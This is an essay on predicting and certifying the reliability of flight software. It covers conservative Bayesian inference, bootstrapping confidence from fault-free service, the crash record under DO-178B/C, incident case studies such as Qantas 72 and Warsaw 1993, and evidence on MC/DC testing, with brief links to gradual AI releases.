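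*Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (Strigini and Povyakalo, 2013) describes a way to predict reliability without guessing the software's failure rate. Engineers use whichever rate makes the prediction worst. Researchers call this conservative Bayesian inference.

Suppose the software has run for 100,000 hours without failing, and the engineers want to know the chance of a million more. Let x be the chance that faulty software gets through 100,000 hours. Its chance of getting through the test and the next million hours, eleven such stretches in all, is x^11. With 95 percent confidence that there are no faults,

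chance of a million more clean hours = (0.95 + 0.05·x^11) / (0.95 + 0.05·x)

The denominator is the chance that the software passes the test, and the numerator is the chance that it passes and then runs for the next million hours without failing. The engineers then look for the failure rate that makes this fraction smallest.

| If faulty, the software fails on average once every | Chance that faulty software passes the test | Chance of a million more clean hours, given that the software passed |
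|---|---|---|
| 10,000 hours | 0.005% | over 99.9% |
| 100,000 hours | 37% | 98.1% |
| 410,000 hours | 78% | 96.4% |
| 1 million hours | 90% | 97.1% |
| 10 million hours | 99% | 99.5% |

Software that fails often would almost certainly have failed the test, so a pass nearly rules out frequent failures. Software that fails very rarely would pass, and would probably also run for the next million hours without failing. The worst case is in between, at about one failure every 410,000 hours, where the software will probably pass the test and then fail in service. Uncertainty about the failure rate can't make that outcome more likely than it is at this worst rate.

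The chance of a million more clean hours is therefore at least 96 percent, whatever the failure rate. Under the uniform prior, a tester's chance of going on to see ten times as many clean hours as they have already seen is only 1/11, or about 9 percent. The test is the same in both cases, so the difference comes from what the engineers had reason to believe beforehand.

### Using each year of service to support the next

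Only a few aircraft of a new airliner type enter service in the first year, so the initial evidence has to cover only the hours they will fly, rather than a billion hours. If nothing goes wrong, those hours become evidence for the next, longer period. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, call this confidence bootstrapping. They developed the mathematics with self-driving vehicles in mind, and Bloomfield and Rushby apply it to aircraft.

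If there is 95 percent confidence beforehand that the software has no faults, 100,000 hours without a failure justify flying another million. If those also pass without a failure, the total of 1.1 million hours justifies 11 million more, and after two more such steps the fleet has flown over 1.4 billion hours. The chance of a failure is at most 3.6 percent at each step. Over all four steps it is at most 5 percent, not 14, because that was the initial chance that the software had any faults.

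A growing fleet accumulates flying hours faster than a fixed one. Bishop and colleagues show that if aircraft enter service at a constant rate, the total hours flown grow with the square of the time. Reaching eleven times the present total therefore takes √11, or about 3.3, times as long as reaching the present total did. A clean first year would then support about 2.3 more years, rather than the ten it would support if the fleet stayed the same size.

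The manufacturer can also limit the risk by slowing production. In one of Bishop and colleagues' examples, a company runs five vehicles for two years and then starts adding ten a month. The period for which it can be 95 percent confident of no mishaps then drops to ten months. If it adds only three a month for the first year, the period never falls below about fifteen months.

### What the method takes for granted

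DO-178C provides no way to calculate the 95 percent. One way to estimate it is from the record of earlier projects. If a tester starts with no opinion about a development method and the method has succeeded in all n projects so far, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance of success in the next at (n + 1)/(n + 2). Reaching 95 percent takes 18 successes in a row.

A past project counts as a success only if its software was reliable enough, and establishing that takes a vast amount of service. The new project also has to resemble the past ones, and nobody has a good measure of how similar two pieces of software are. Littlewood and Strigini thought records of past projects could support only modest claims. The theory behind such inferences also needs testing, and *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, 2014) proposes experiments to do so.

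Bishop and colleagues show that the argument still works, with small changes, if the engineers are confident that the failure rate is negligible over the period in question, even if they don't believe the software is free of faults. This prior is easier to defend for a complex program, but a rate that is negligible over the first year may not be negligible over the life of the fleet.

Past flying hours are also good evidence only if future flights resemble past ones. Hours flown without failure in summer are weak evidence of safety in winter, and an update can introduce faults that the old version didn't have. After an update, the old record still helps if engineers can show that the change made the software no less safe. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes recent work on combining evidence from before and after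 a change.

Finally, the calculation only works while the software has not failed. One failure proves that the software is imperfect, and the 95 percent confidence no longer holds. Authorities can then order a correction or ground the fleet, so airlines don't have to scrap the aircraft, and a separate model by Bishop suggests that finding and fixing faults makes a fleet safer in the long run. But engineers need new grounds for trusting the corrected program.

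### Who bears the early risk

Philip Koopman, who works on the safety of self-driving cars, has criticised bootstrapping that starts with only tests and accumulating experience. Bloomfield and Rushby say he accepts bootstrapping when there is justified confidence at the start, but they concede his point that early users bear more risk than later ones.

The example with 95 percent confidence shows how much more. In the first step, a 3.6 percent chance of failure over a million hours averages 36 failures per billion hours, well above the target of one. In the fourth step, the same 3.6 percent chance is spread over 1.3 billion hours, which averages about 0.03 failures per billion hours.

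Bloomfield and Rushby reply that this is ethical as long as the risk is tolerable from the start, and that service without failures then lowers the estimate further. These figures are the highest risks that engineers cannot yet rule out. The program does not change between the first year and the fourth step, so if it has no faults, the first passengers were as safe as later ones.

This is a reasonable reply, but someone still has to decide what counts as tolerable, and the people on the early flights probably won't know that their risk is harder to rule out. Bishop and colleagues acknowledge that limiting the risk of each step is a more modest goal than aviation's, which is to establish before service that the risk is low enough for the whole life of an aircraft type. A company can reduce the early risk by gathering stronger evidence or testing for longer before service, or by putting fewer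 aircraft into service at first.

### Why each kind of evidence needs the other

The same formulas show what prior evidence and clean hours contribute, separately and together. The column for clean hours alone assumes a uniform prior. This is generous, because a worst-case calculation with no prior confidence would guarantee nothing.

| Length of the next period | Chance of no failure, from clean hours alone | From 95% prior confidence alone | From both |
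|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the clean hours so far | 91% | at least 95% | at least 99.8% |
| The same as the clean hours so far | 50% | at least 95% | at least 98.7% |
| Ten times the clean hours so far | 9% | at least 95% | at least 96.4% |
| A hundred times the clean hours so far | 1% | at least 95% | at least 95.3% |

Nearly all the confidence that software will stay safe over a long period comes from evidence gathered before it enters service. Service experience adds most when the period ahead is short. If that period is as long as the clean record so far, the record cuts the largest possible risk from 5 percent to 1.3 percent. A fleet that expands gradually can keep each step short.

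LeCun's sequence of gradually wider releases resembles bootstrapping. This theory supports such a sequence for systems that must almost never fail, but only if the engineers have good reason to think the system is free of dangerous faults before the first users get it. Periods in which nothing goes wrong then give the engineers confidence to release it more widely.

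## How safe has certified flight software been?

Testing cannot show that software fails less than once in a billion hours, so the best available measure is its record in service. Rushby wrote in 2011 that nobody had attributed a crash in passenger service to software error. In *The Efficacy of DO-178B*, Daniels (2014) wrote that more than 22,000 certified jets were in service and that nobody had attributed a hull loss in passenger service to software failure. A hull loss is an accident that destroys an aircraft or damages it too badly to be worth repairing. Daniels, a flight software engineer, called this record "a comforting and surprising result."

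The claim still appears to hold in late 2026, as long as the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes don't count as software failures. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026), which covers accidents through 2025, lists three passenger hull losses for that year: a cabin fire on a parked aircraft, a collision with an army helicopter, and an aircraft that overturned on landing. Boeing mentions no software problem in its short descriptions of them.

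The cause of one recent crash is still unresolved. On 12 June 2025 an Air India Boeing 787 crashed soon after taking off from Ahmedabad, and only one of the 242 people on board survived, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *2025 Safety Report* (2026). Boeing left this crash out of its statistics because the international group that classifies accidents had classed it as "unknown or undetermined". If investigators blame software, the claim will no longer be true.

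### What the claim leaves out

The words "in passenger service" exclude military aircraft and test flights, so the claim doesn't cover the crash of an Airbus A400M, a new military transport, near Seville in May 2015. The aircraft was on a test flight before delivery, and four of the six people on board were killed. Three of its four engines stopped responding properly, reportedly because someone installing the engine-control software had accidentally erased data it needed.

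The terms "crash" and "hull loss" don't cover flights on which software failed and people were hurt but the aircraft landed. There have been several such flights, including the 2008 Qantas flight described below and one in October 2025 on which a JetBlue A320 pitched down. The JetBlue incident led Airbus to recall about 6,000 aircraft. Pilots also prevent some software failures from becoming crashes. Daniels worries that aviation has relied less on automation than people suppose, because crews have been able to take over when it failed.

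The claim also depends on what investigators blame. When software that met its requirements contributes to a crash, they may attribute the crash to the pilots, the weather or the design of the aircraft, and then it doesn't count against the software.

A count of crashes caused by software leaves out the crashes that software has prevented. Rushby gives the example of a system that warns pilots when they are about to fly into the ground. Half of all aviation deaths used to happen when disoriented pilots flew working aircraft into terrain. The warning system, which depends on software, has largely eliminated these accidents.

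### Putting a number on it

Boeing counts 1.969 billion flight hours by commercial jets from 1959 to the end of 2025. The total excludes small jets, commercial aircraft in military service, and jets made in China, the Soviet Union and its successor states.

If software causes λ crashes per flight hour on average, the chance of seeing none in N hours is e^(−λN), as it was for failures in testing. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians often look for the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance:

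e^(−λN) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20)/N ≈ 3/N

If we count none of the crashes as software failures, the rule of three gives a 95 percent upper bound on the rate of software-caused crashes of 3 divided by 1,969 million flight hours, or about 1.5 per billion flight hours.

That figure is too low for modern software because the total includes flights by the later Comets and other early jets that used little or no software to control the aircraft. The Flight Safety Foundation reported Boeing's total as 1.26 billion hours at the end of 2014, so jets flew about 709 million hours in the next eleven years. Counting only those hours raises the upper bound to about 4.2 crashes per billion hours, though some of these flights were still on old aircraft.

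This is still a very good average. If every jet since 2014 had only just met the one-in-a-billion target for each of the assumed 100 catastrophic failure conditions, system failures of all kinds would have caused about 70 catastrophes in those eleven years.

But the average is weak evidence about any particular program. Boeing's hours come from more than thirty aircraft types, whose computers run different programs in successive versions. A version that has flown for a million hours accounts for about 0.05 percent of the total. Only those hours count toward its crash rate, so if it has never caused a crash, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3,000 crashes per billion hours.

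A dangerous program could therefore easily go unnoticed in the total. Suppose one version would cause a crash every 5 million hours on average, and airlines have flown it for 1 million hours. There is an 82 percent chance that it hasn't caused a crash yet. If it hasn't, the worldwide record would still be clean, even though this program's failure rate is 200 times the target for a single failure condition.

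Other programs' hours are relevant only if their developers worked in a similar way, which the number of hours flown can't establish.

Rushby's doubts about Level A software come partly from several incidents involving software that had flown far fewer than a billion hours. He therefore thinks the failure rate of recent software may be about one in 10 million hours, or worse. That rate includes failures that did not lead to a crash.

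Rushby then uses this rate to estimate how likely such software is to be imperfect. Manufacturers test complete aircraft extensively, though they take no credit for this under DO-178B, and he thinks it plausible that such testing limits the chance that imperfect software fails to one in 1,000. For the overall failure rate to be one in 10 million, the chance that the software is imperfect would have to be about one in 10,000. Rushby offers this as a rough possibility, and it is far higher than the one in a billion that a literal reading of the record would suggest.

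### Malaysia Airlines near Perth, 2005

On 1 August 2005 a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 was climbing on autopilot after take-off from Perth, Australia. At about 36,500 feet its instruments began to show that it was close to flying too fast and too slowly at the same time. The nose rose to about 18 degrees and the aircraft climbed to around 41,000 feet. Its airspeed fell from 270 knots to 158, which set off the warning for a stall, in which the wings no longer produce enough lift.

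The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset event, 240 km north-west of Perth, WA* (2007) traces the problem to a unit that supplies other systems with the aircraft's speed, altitude and motion. The unit had six accelerometers so that it could keep working if one broke. One had broken in June 2001 and was producing falsely high readings, which the software ignored. But the software did not check the stored record of this failure when the unit restarted. When another accelerometer failed in August 2005, the software stopped using that one and began using the one that had been broken for four years.

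The error had been in every version of the software. In one early version, other functions happened to suppress it, but an update in December 1998 changed those functions and the error could take effect again. The manufacturers had tested the unit against its requirements, but no test reproduced the whole sequence of a sensor failing with high readings, a restart, and a second sensor failing.

The unit's ability to work with broken parts also helped hide the danger. Because it still had enough working sensors after the first one broke, no rule required the airline to replace the unit. Engineers call this failure masking, and the incident is the main example in *The Dangers of Failure Masking in Fault-Tolerant Software*.

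The captain disconnected the autopilot and lowered the nose. The automatic throttle, acting on false data, then added power, and the nose rose again. The crew had no checklist for unreliable airspeed on this aircraft, because its designers had expected the unit to handle such faults by itself. They flew back to Perth by hand and landed safely. The ATSB recorded no injuries or damage and classed the event as a serious incident.

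A function in the flight control computer made the upset less severe by comparing the unit's readings with those from a backup and limiting extreme values. Boeing had included the function to guard against false readings from the unit. Analysis and testing during development then indicated that such readings could not occur, but Boeing kept the function anyway.

### Qantas flight 72, 2008

On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth, suddenly pitched down while cruising at 37,000 feet. Its flight control computers had acted on false readings of the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The wing stalls if this angle gets too large, so the computers are designed to push the nose down before that happens.

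The aircraft had three units that supplied this angle, and the computers normally used the average of two of them. If either differed sharply from the other readings, the computers went back to an earlier value for 1.2 seconds and then accepted the next readings. This worked for a single false reading, or spike, and for most patterns of several spikes. But if a second spike was present 1.2 seconds after the first one began, the computers treated it as genuine.

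One unit began producing spikes about two minutes before the aircraft pitched down. According to the ATSB's *In-flight upset, 154 km west of Learmonth, WA* (2011), the spike that got through gave an angle of 50.6 degrees. The captain pulled back on the control stick immediately, but the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds. The pitch-down threw almost everyone who wasn't strapped in against the ceiling. A milder one followed less than three minutes later, and the crew diverted to Learmonth, in Western Australia.

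At least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, 12 of them seriously. At least 60 passengers had been sitting with their seat belts unfastened.

Airbus engineers had introduced this flaw while fixing another one. Flight tests before certification revealed a problem with the original way of processing the readings, so the engineers redesigned it in 1991 and 1992. They reviewed, analysed, simulated and tested the new design, but nobody considered two spikes 1.2 seconds apart. Airbus developed revisions of this software to Level A, the strictest certification level.

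The ATSB thought it very unlikely that the flaw could have destroyed the aircraft. The computers had already commanded nearly the strongest nose-down movement these functions could produce, and their fault detection would normally disable part of the system after two such events. The effect would have been much weaker closer to the ground. The ATSB therefore classed the failure as hazardous rather than catastrophic.

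This was the only such event in more than 28 million hours flown by A330s and the similar A340s, a rate of less than 3.6 per 100 million hours. The limit for hazardous failures is ten per 100 million hours, so the ATSB concluded that the flaw was within the limit, though still very undesirable. One event is weak evidence for this conclusion, because the method behind the rule of three, applied to one event instead of none, gives an upper bound of about 17 per 100 million hours, which is above the limit.

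The fault also stayed hidden through about sixteen years of A330 and A340 flights before it hurt anyone.

### Lufthansa at Warsaw, 1993

In the thrust-reverser example, an aircraft that touched down on one side first could not use reverse thrust until its weight settled. Something similar happened to a Lufthansa Airbus A320 in Warsaw on 14 September 1993.

The official account is the Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994). On this aircraft, the reversers would open only if both main landing-gear shock absorbers were compressed, which took a load of at least 6.3 tonnes on each. The same condition released the spoilers, wing panels that reduce lift after landing and so press the wheels onto the runway. The spoilers could also open if the wheels on both sides were turning faster than 72 knots. The wheel brakes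 had a separate condition that also depended on wheel speed.

A storm front was crossing the airport as the aircraft approached. Pilots who had just landed had reported sudden changes in the wind, so the Lufthansa crew flew about 20 knots faster than normal, as their manual allowed. The control tower's wind information was out of date, and the aircraft landed with a strong tailwind, which further increased its speed over the ground.

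The right wheels touched down 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway, and the pilots thought that both sides were on the ground. The left landing gear leg did not compress until nine seconds later, 1,525 metres along the runway. The spoilers and reversers started to work only then, and the wheel brakes took another four seconds. The runway was covered in water, and the tyres slid. The aircraft left the end of the runway at 72 knots, hit an embankment and caught fire. One of the pilots and a passenger died, and 51 of the other 68 people on board were seriously hurt.

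No backup activated, and the crew could not override the rule to open the spoilers or reversers themselves. They could still have taken off again for another approach, which the Warsaw commission considered justified. The commission attributed the accident to the crew's incorrect decisions and actions, and added that the design of the braking systems and gaps in the manual had affected what they did. It recommended that Airbus look into an emergency override.

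The accident killed two people, and Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A320-211 D-AIPN, Tuesday 14 September 1993* lists the aircraft as destroyed and written off. It was therefore a fatal hull loss in passenger service, and software contributed to it by doing what its designers had specified. It is consistent with the claim only because the commission did not attribute it to software. The commission's choice of causes is open to dispute. RVS's *The A320 Accident in Warsaw*, a page from a computer science group at Bielefeld University, refers to an analysis which found that the commission mentioned some fundamental causes in its account but left them out of its final list.

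### Wrong requirements and wrong code

Daniels uses Warsaw as an example of a wider pattern. A collection of computer-related incidents compiled by Peter Ladkin, who led the Bielefeld group, shows that in most cases the software correctly followed a requirement that was unsafe in a situation nobody had foreseen. Very few incidents seem to have happened because software failed to meet its requirements. Rushby goes further, writing that essentially all flight software failures came from improper requirements and none from programming errors. He thinks the weak point may be the step where requirements for a whole system are turned into high-level requirements for its software.

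Daniels says that even Level A software is "far from defect-free", and cites an analysis of the software in a military transport aircraft, the Lockheed C-130J. Even the code written in the best-performing programming language had about one anomaly in every 250 lines. An anomaly is not necessarily dangerous, and few faults of this kind seem to have caused trouble in flight.

The evidence for the pattern is limited because companies do not publish their internal data. Rushby points out that outsiders learn about a fault only when it causes an incident that somebody investigates. The ATSB also found that nobody had systematically studied how software design problems contribute to flight control system failures.

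It can also be hard to tell whether the requirement or the code was wrong. At Warsaw the requirement was clearly at fault, because the software followed a written rule that did not suit the landing. The Malaysia Airlines case is less clear. The ATSB described an error in how the software chose sensors, and said the requirements used for testing did not include the conditions behind the upset. It did not say whether any requirement called for the software to check for old failures after a restart.

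In the Qantas case, the ATSB thought the label "incomplete requirements" might not be very useful. A requirement to withstand repeated spikes would probably have helped, but the engineers would realistically have written one only if they had already found this problem or a similar one. Investigators can describe almost any unforeseen failure afterwards as a missing requirement. The pattern that Rushby and Daniels found is therefore partly a matter of definition, but it still matters for safety, because checking code against its requirements could not have prevented the Warsaw accident.

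The same distinction determines whether to count the 737 MAX crashes of October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people. In both, the MCAS function repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from a single sensor, as its specification allowed. If software fails only when it departs from its requirements, neither crash counts, and the upper bound stays at 1.5 per billion hours. If following a dangerous specification is also a failure, Warsaw counts too, and the claim was already wrong when Rushby and Daniels made it. Three crashes in 1,969 million hours would raise the upper bound to about 3.9 per billion, or more if other old accidents also qualify. The narrow definition fits what DO-178C is meant to ensure, but the broad one is closer to what matters to passengers.

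## Is the certification standard the reason for the record?

The first version of DO-178 appeared in 1982, and no investigator has since blamed a crash in passenger service on code that departed from its requirements. In *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway warn against concluding from this that the standard works, because a third factor, such as careful developers, could produce both full compliance and safe software. Nobody has measured how closely compliance and safety are correlated.

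### The missing data

Daniels found no public data on how many defects Level A software contains, whether software developed to higher levels has fewer, or what any single objective contributes. The ideal study would compare the service histories of programs developed to different levels, but Daniels doubted that such records existed or that companies would release them.

Daniels therefore proposed an experiment on an existing open-source program, such as OpenSSL, which encrypts internet traffic. One team would verify it to Level D. A second would verify it to Level C, then do the extra work for Level B, and finally Level A. The researchers would compare how many defects each level exposed with how much effort it took.

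This experiment would show what the extra work finds, but with only two teams, a difference between Levels D and C might just mean that one team was better. Because the program would already exist, the teams would probably have to work out its requirements from its behaviour, so the experiment would reveal little about wrong requirements, which seem to have caused most of the known incidents.

The FAA and three other US government bodies sponsored a two-year study of dependable software by the National Research Council, part of the National Academies. Rushby lists uncertainty about the value of certification among the reasons for the study in *Sufficient Evidence?*. The resulting report, *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), concluded that existing certification schemes had "a mixed record", with some largely ineffective and some counterproductive. The report covered schemes across many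 industries, so it doesn't follow that DO-178B was one of the bad ones. The committee also complained that reliable data on software failures, and on which development methods work, were hard to find.

### Comparing Level A with Level B

The closest thing to a published comparison of software levels comes from Andy German, who led a group at the British company QinetiQ that advised the Ministry of Defence on certifying military aircraft. In 2003 he reported what analysts had found in the software of several aircraft, which Daniels says included the C-130J transport. The programs were 3,000 to 300,000 lines long and did jobs such as controlling engines and managing fuel.

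The analysts used static analysis, which means examining code without running it. Software tools traced the order in which instructions could run and looked for data the program might use before setting it. People then compared what each path through the code would do with what the specification required. Much of this happened after the developers had finished testing.

Anomaly rates varied widely between programming languages. Code in C averaged one anomaly in every 6 to 38 lines, depending on the program. Ada, a language designed for military systems, averaged one in 40. SPARK, a restricted form of Ada that is easier to analyse, had the lowest rate, the one in 250 that Daniels cites. Only about 1 percent of the anomalies had safety implications. German put the safety-critical software on a typical military aircraft at about 500,000 lines. Even if all of it were in SPARK, these rates would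 imply about 2,000 anomalies, perhaps 20 of which would matter for safety.

German found no significant difference in anomaly rates between Level A and Level B code. This casts some doubt on the standard, because developers do the extra work at Level A to gain confidence that the software is correct. The choice of programming language seemed to matter much more.

German published no figures for the two levels, so readers can't tell how many programs were in each group or how large a difference the comparison could have missed. Level A programs may also have been harder to write, in which case similar anomaly rates could mean that the extra checking helped. Differences between languages may have other causes too, since a company that chooses SPARK may be more careful in other ways. German also did not compare certified code with similar code developed without DO-178B, so the result can't show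 how much the standard as a whole helps.

### Does MC/DC find faults that other tests miss?

The best-known technical difference between Levels A and B is MC/DC, which requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Some people in the aviation industry called it expensive and ineffective, but companies did not publish the data to support this.

Dupuy and Leveson (2000), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the MCDC Coverage Criterion*, tried modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) on about 6,000 lines of C that kept HETE-2, a NASA science satellite, pointed correctly. They first tested the software against its specification and found several errors. They then measured coverage, found that these tests had not run much of the error-handling code, and wrote more tests to reach MC/DC.

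The software passed most of the new tests, but the extra work exposed some errors the first tests had missed. If one sun sensor failed permanently, the software ignored the others as well, and a wrong reading from a magnetic sensor could crash the program.

A third error arose when programmers changed how the software recorded that the satellite's solar panels were open but did not update all of the code. Some of it still treated the panels as folded, and so used the wrong figures for how the satellite's mass was distributed. The effect was too small to notice in ordinary tests.

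These results fit all three purposes that Rushby suggests for MC/DC. It made the testing more thorough, revealed checks in the code that the specification had left out, and exposed a function that the program no longer needed. It doesn't always expose unneeded code, though, since German reported "surprising amounts of dead code" in software developed to Levels A and B.

However, the satellite study is better evidence for measuring coverage in general than for MC/DC. Only 11 percent of the decisions in the program had more than one condition, and for the rest, MC/DC is the same as the decision coverage required at Level B. Dupuy and Leveson describe one problem that only MC/DC would have caught, and that problem would have done no damage. Decision coverage could also have caught the more important error with the solar panels, though Dupuy and Leveson attribute this to how the programmer happened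 to write the condition.

Measuring coverage and designing the extra tests took about 40 percent of the total testing time. Dupuy and Leveson did not check whether spending that time on code reviews or on more tests from the specification would have found as many errors. They acknowledge that one program is too little evidence for a firm conclusion.

In a study at MicroPilot, a drone company, Hemmati, Arefin and Loewen (2018) applied MC/DC to the conditions in a model of the specification instead of the code. Their tests covered the code better than tests that exercised every transition in the model, and found three new faults. This supports the general idea of testing conditions one at a time, but DO-178C's objective is coverage of the code.

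How testers reach full coverage also affects how well the tests find faults. Tests that a tool generates just to achieve MC/DC can run a faulty line without revealing the fault, because the wrong value never reaches an output that anyone checks. DO-178C reduces this problem by making testers work from the requirements and state the expected output. Programmers can also make MC/DC easier to satisfy by splitting complex decisions into simple ones, which can make the tests less effective.

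### How much of the record could be due to DO-178B?

Rushby makes a rough estimate by working backward from the record. He divides a failure rate of one in 10 million hours by the one in 1,000 chance that imperfect software fails after heavy testing of the whole aircraft. The result is about a one in 10,000 chance that software developed to DO-178B Level A is imperfect.

Both inputs are informed guesses. The first comes from a handful of incidents. The second was not measured, and the answer is very sensitive to it. If testing the whole aircraft showed that imperfect software fails only once in 100,000 hours, the calculated chance of imperfection would be one in 100. The better the testing, the less the standard needs to have achieved to explain the record. Rushby also admits to taking a shortcut in the mathematics, because the formula for possibly perfect software applies to the chance of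 failure on a single demand, while the record is a rate per hour.

The known incidents also suggest that one in 10,000 is too favourable. If each Level A program had a one in 10,000 chance of being imperfect and airlines were flying 1,000 of them, there would be only about a 10 percent chance that any of them was imperfect. Yet the flight control software on Qantas flight 72, whose revisions Airbus had developed to Level A, was imperfect, and Rushby cites several other incidents involving software.

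Imperfect programs are therefore probably more common than this, and they must fail much less often than once in 1,000 hours to fit the record. The Qantas fault caused one upset in more than 28 million hours. If that is typical, flight software has a good record partly because its remaining faults rarely matter, not because nearly all of it is perfect.

In the calculation, DO-178B also gets credit for everything that happened before the aircraft was tested, including the programmers' skill. Rushby calls some of the flaws behind the incidents egregious and wonders how they got through DO-178B. The standard may be a weaker guarantee than it seems, and other things may account for much of the record.

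### Other explanations for the record

*Nothing is Certain but Doubt and Tests* (2014), a paper from the same workshop as Daniels's, explains why it is hard to isolate the effect of a standard. The quality of software also depends on engineers' skills, management, tools and resources. Companies interpret the same standard differently, and no company works exactly as it describes.

One alternative explanation is that the companies are unusually good at developing safe software. Rushby notes that relatively few firms develop aircraft systems, and that most of them have long experience and a culture of safety. Such firms can be expected to fulfill the purpose of a standard rather than do the minimum it requires. Several people at the workshop thought the best teams would still produce acceptably safe software without the standards.

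*Safety Expertise and the Perils of Novelty*, by McCormick, Graydon and colleagues, also argues that following the standards isn't enough without expertise. It describes an airliner with four generator control units installed close together beneath a galley sink, which overflowed and ruined all four. The guidance for aircraft systems tells engineers to look for single causes that could disable several supposedly independent parts, but an engineer still has to recognise that an overflowing sink could be one.

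The evidence that safety culture explains the record better than the standard does is mostly the judgement of experienced people. Outsourcing offers a possible test. Rushby warned in 2011 that the industry was sending a great deal of software work to companies in countries without a tradition of safety culture, and supervising it less closely. If culture matters more than the standard, quality should have fallen. Investigators still haven't attributed a passenger crash to a programming error, but crashes are so rare that a moderate decline in quality could go unnoticed for many years.

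Another explanation is that aircraft change slowly. Rushby points out that airliners are all fundamentally similar and that major innovations come 10 or 20 years apart, so a standard has time to keep up. A single standard might work less well for medical devices, which vary much more.

There is some indirect evidence that slow change helps. The National Research Council cites a US Food and Drug Administration study of 3,140 medical device recalls between 1992 and 1998. Faulty software caused 242 of them, and in 192 of these cases, changes made after the software's original release had introduced the fault. Software changes also played a part in the Malaysia Airlines and Qantas incidents.

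A third possibility is that the supervision matters more than the text of the standard. The authorities and their designated engineers supervise the work, and aircraft manufacturers also supervise their suppliers, which makes it less likely that a safety problem will be missed where one company's system connects to another's. But nobody seems to have published a comparison of fault rates between closely and loosely supervised projects, even though companies say that some assessors are stricter than others.

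Finally, pilots sometimes save the aircraft when software fails. In February 2005 an Airbus A340 was flying from Hong Kong to London when one engine lost power and a second began to falter. A computer that managed the fuel had partly failed, and faulty logic in its software kept it in control despite a working backup. The pilot diverted to Amsterdam and landed safely. The captain of the Malaysia Airlines 777 also recovered from a software failure. Daniels sees growing evidence that crews are becoming less able to do this, and cites the crashes of Colgan Air flight 3407 and Air France flight 447, both in 2009.

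Pilot intervention can explain why software failures seldom become crashes, but not why the failures are rare. If Rushby's rough figure of one failure in 10 million hours is right, most of the safety comes from whatever happens before the pilot has to intervene.

These explanations also overlap with the standard. Graydon and Holloway distinguish several things people might mean by saying that a standard works. It might limit how uncertain anyone should be about the software's safety, or prevent mistakes that have caused trouble before. It might also teach developers good practice, or keep out incompetent companies because they can't meet it. Or it might just give the authorities leverage, since they can refuse approval until a company adopts a safer design.

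In the last two cases, experienced firms and close supervision are partly how the standard works, so they are not really competing explanations. Separating the effects would require examples of one without the other, such as skilled teams working without a standard or inexperienced teams following one closely.

### Why each objective is there

Not knowing what works makes it hard to judge which objectives can be dropped or replaced. People who want cheaper certification argue that some objectives are unnecessary, and Daniels worries that the industry could stop doing something important without realising it. Rushby sees the same problem when a company proposes a new method. DO-178B lets a company replace an objective if the replacement serves the same intent, but it seldom states the intent. For example, a new method might match MC/DC's thoroughness but not force developers to write detailed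 requirements the way MC/DC does.

In *Explicate '78*, Holloway and Graydon tried to recover the reasons by rewriting DO-178C as an assurance case. An assurance case is a more general form of a safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. An assurance case divides its main conclusion into smaller claims, cites evidence for them, and explains why they support the conclusion.

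At Level D, the conclusion that the software is acceptably safe depends on two main claims. The first is that the high-level requirements properly reflect what the wider system needs from the software, and the second is that the finished program properly carries out those requirements. A separate argument for trusting the evidence is based on things like planning, version control and quality assurance. The higher levels add further claims and more independent checking.

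Holloway and Graydon kept as close as they could to the text of DO-178C and avoided guessing what its writers meant. Where the text gave no reason for an objective, they could only write a trivial one. The standard's committee had tried to write a full rationale. Its members agreed that nearly all the objectives were necessary, but they often disagreed about why, and even more about which levels each objective should apply to.

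With that caveat, Holloway and Graydon found the main argument generally reasonable, but they thought the supporting arguments were hard to judge without the details of a real project. For example, developers have to show three things about their high-level requirements at Level D and six at Level C. Whether three are enough depends on what the requirements are and how much confidence the project needs.

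They also found that DO-178C assumes developers' documents are complete, but has no objective that directly requires developers to show that their software requirements are complete. The standard relies on the separate safety process for that. In the case of Qantas flight 72, neither process had produced a requirement to withstand repeated spikes.

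## How much of flight software's safety was learned from accidents and incidents?

Experience may also have contributed to the good record. Airlines have flown jets since 1952, and engineers have had many crashes and near-crashes to learn from. John Downer, who studies science and technology at the University of Bristol, argues that jetliners are safe because of this experience. If that is true of their software too, flight software supports the argument for making AI safe by iteration much more than its approval process suggests.

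### Downer's argument

Engineers can't test a system for a billion hours, so they rely partly on backups. They can establish by testing that a unit has, say, a one in 10,000 chance of failing over some period. If an identical unit can take over, and the two fail independently, they can then calculate that the chance of losing both is one in 100 million.

Downer (2017) argues in *The Aviation Paradox* that neither step can support claims about such rare failures. A test is informative only if it resembles real use in every way that matters, and nobody has a complete list of those ways. For example, engineers fire dead birds into a running jet engine to see whether it survives. They use freshly killed birds because thawed ones have lost moisture, but experts still argue about which type of bird to use, how many, and how fast to fire them. The multiplication is also doubtful, because birds fly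 in flocks and can hit two engines at once.

Small inaccuracies like these don't matter for most products. But if engineers claim one failure in a billion hours and have overlooked a dangerous situation that comes up once in 10 million hours, the true failure rate is 100 times what they claim. Downer calls this a "march of nines" in *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*. To get from 99.99 to 99.999 percent reliability, engineers have to anticipate situations ten times rarer.

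The paradox in Downer's title is that, by this reasoning, nobody should be able to predict how reliable a new jetliner will be, or build one that meets the target. Yet most such predictions have turned out to be right. They can be checked because airlines fly thousands of nearly identical jets for decades.

His explanation is that the predictions don't really depend on the tests and calculations. A new jetliner is very similar to older ones, and authorities know how often those failed. They check that the changes haven't made anything worse, then assume the new aircraft will be about as reliable as the older ones. Armies similarly judge the reliability of rifles by how often they have failed before.

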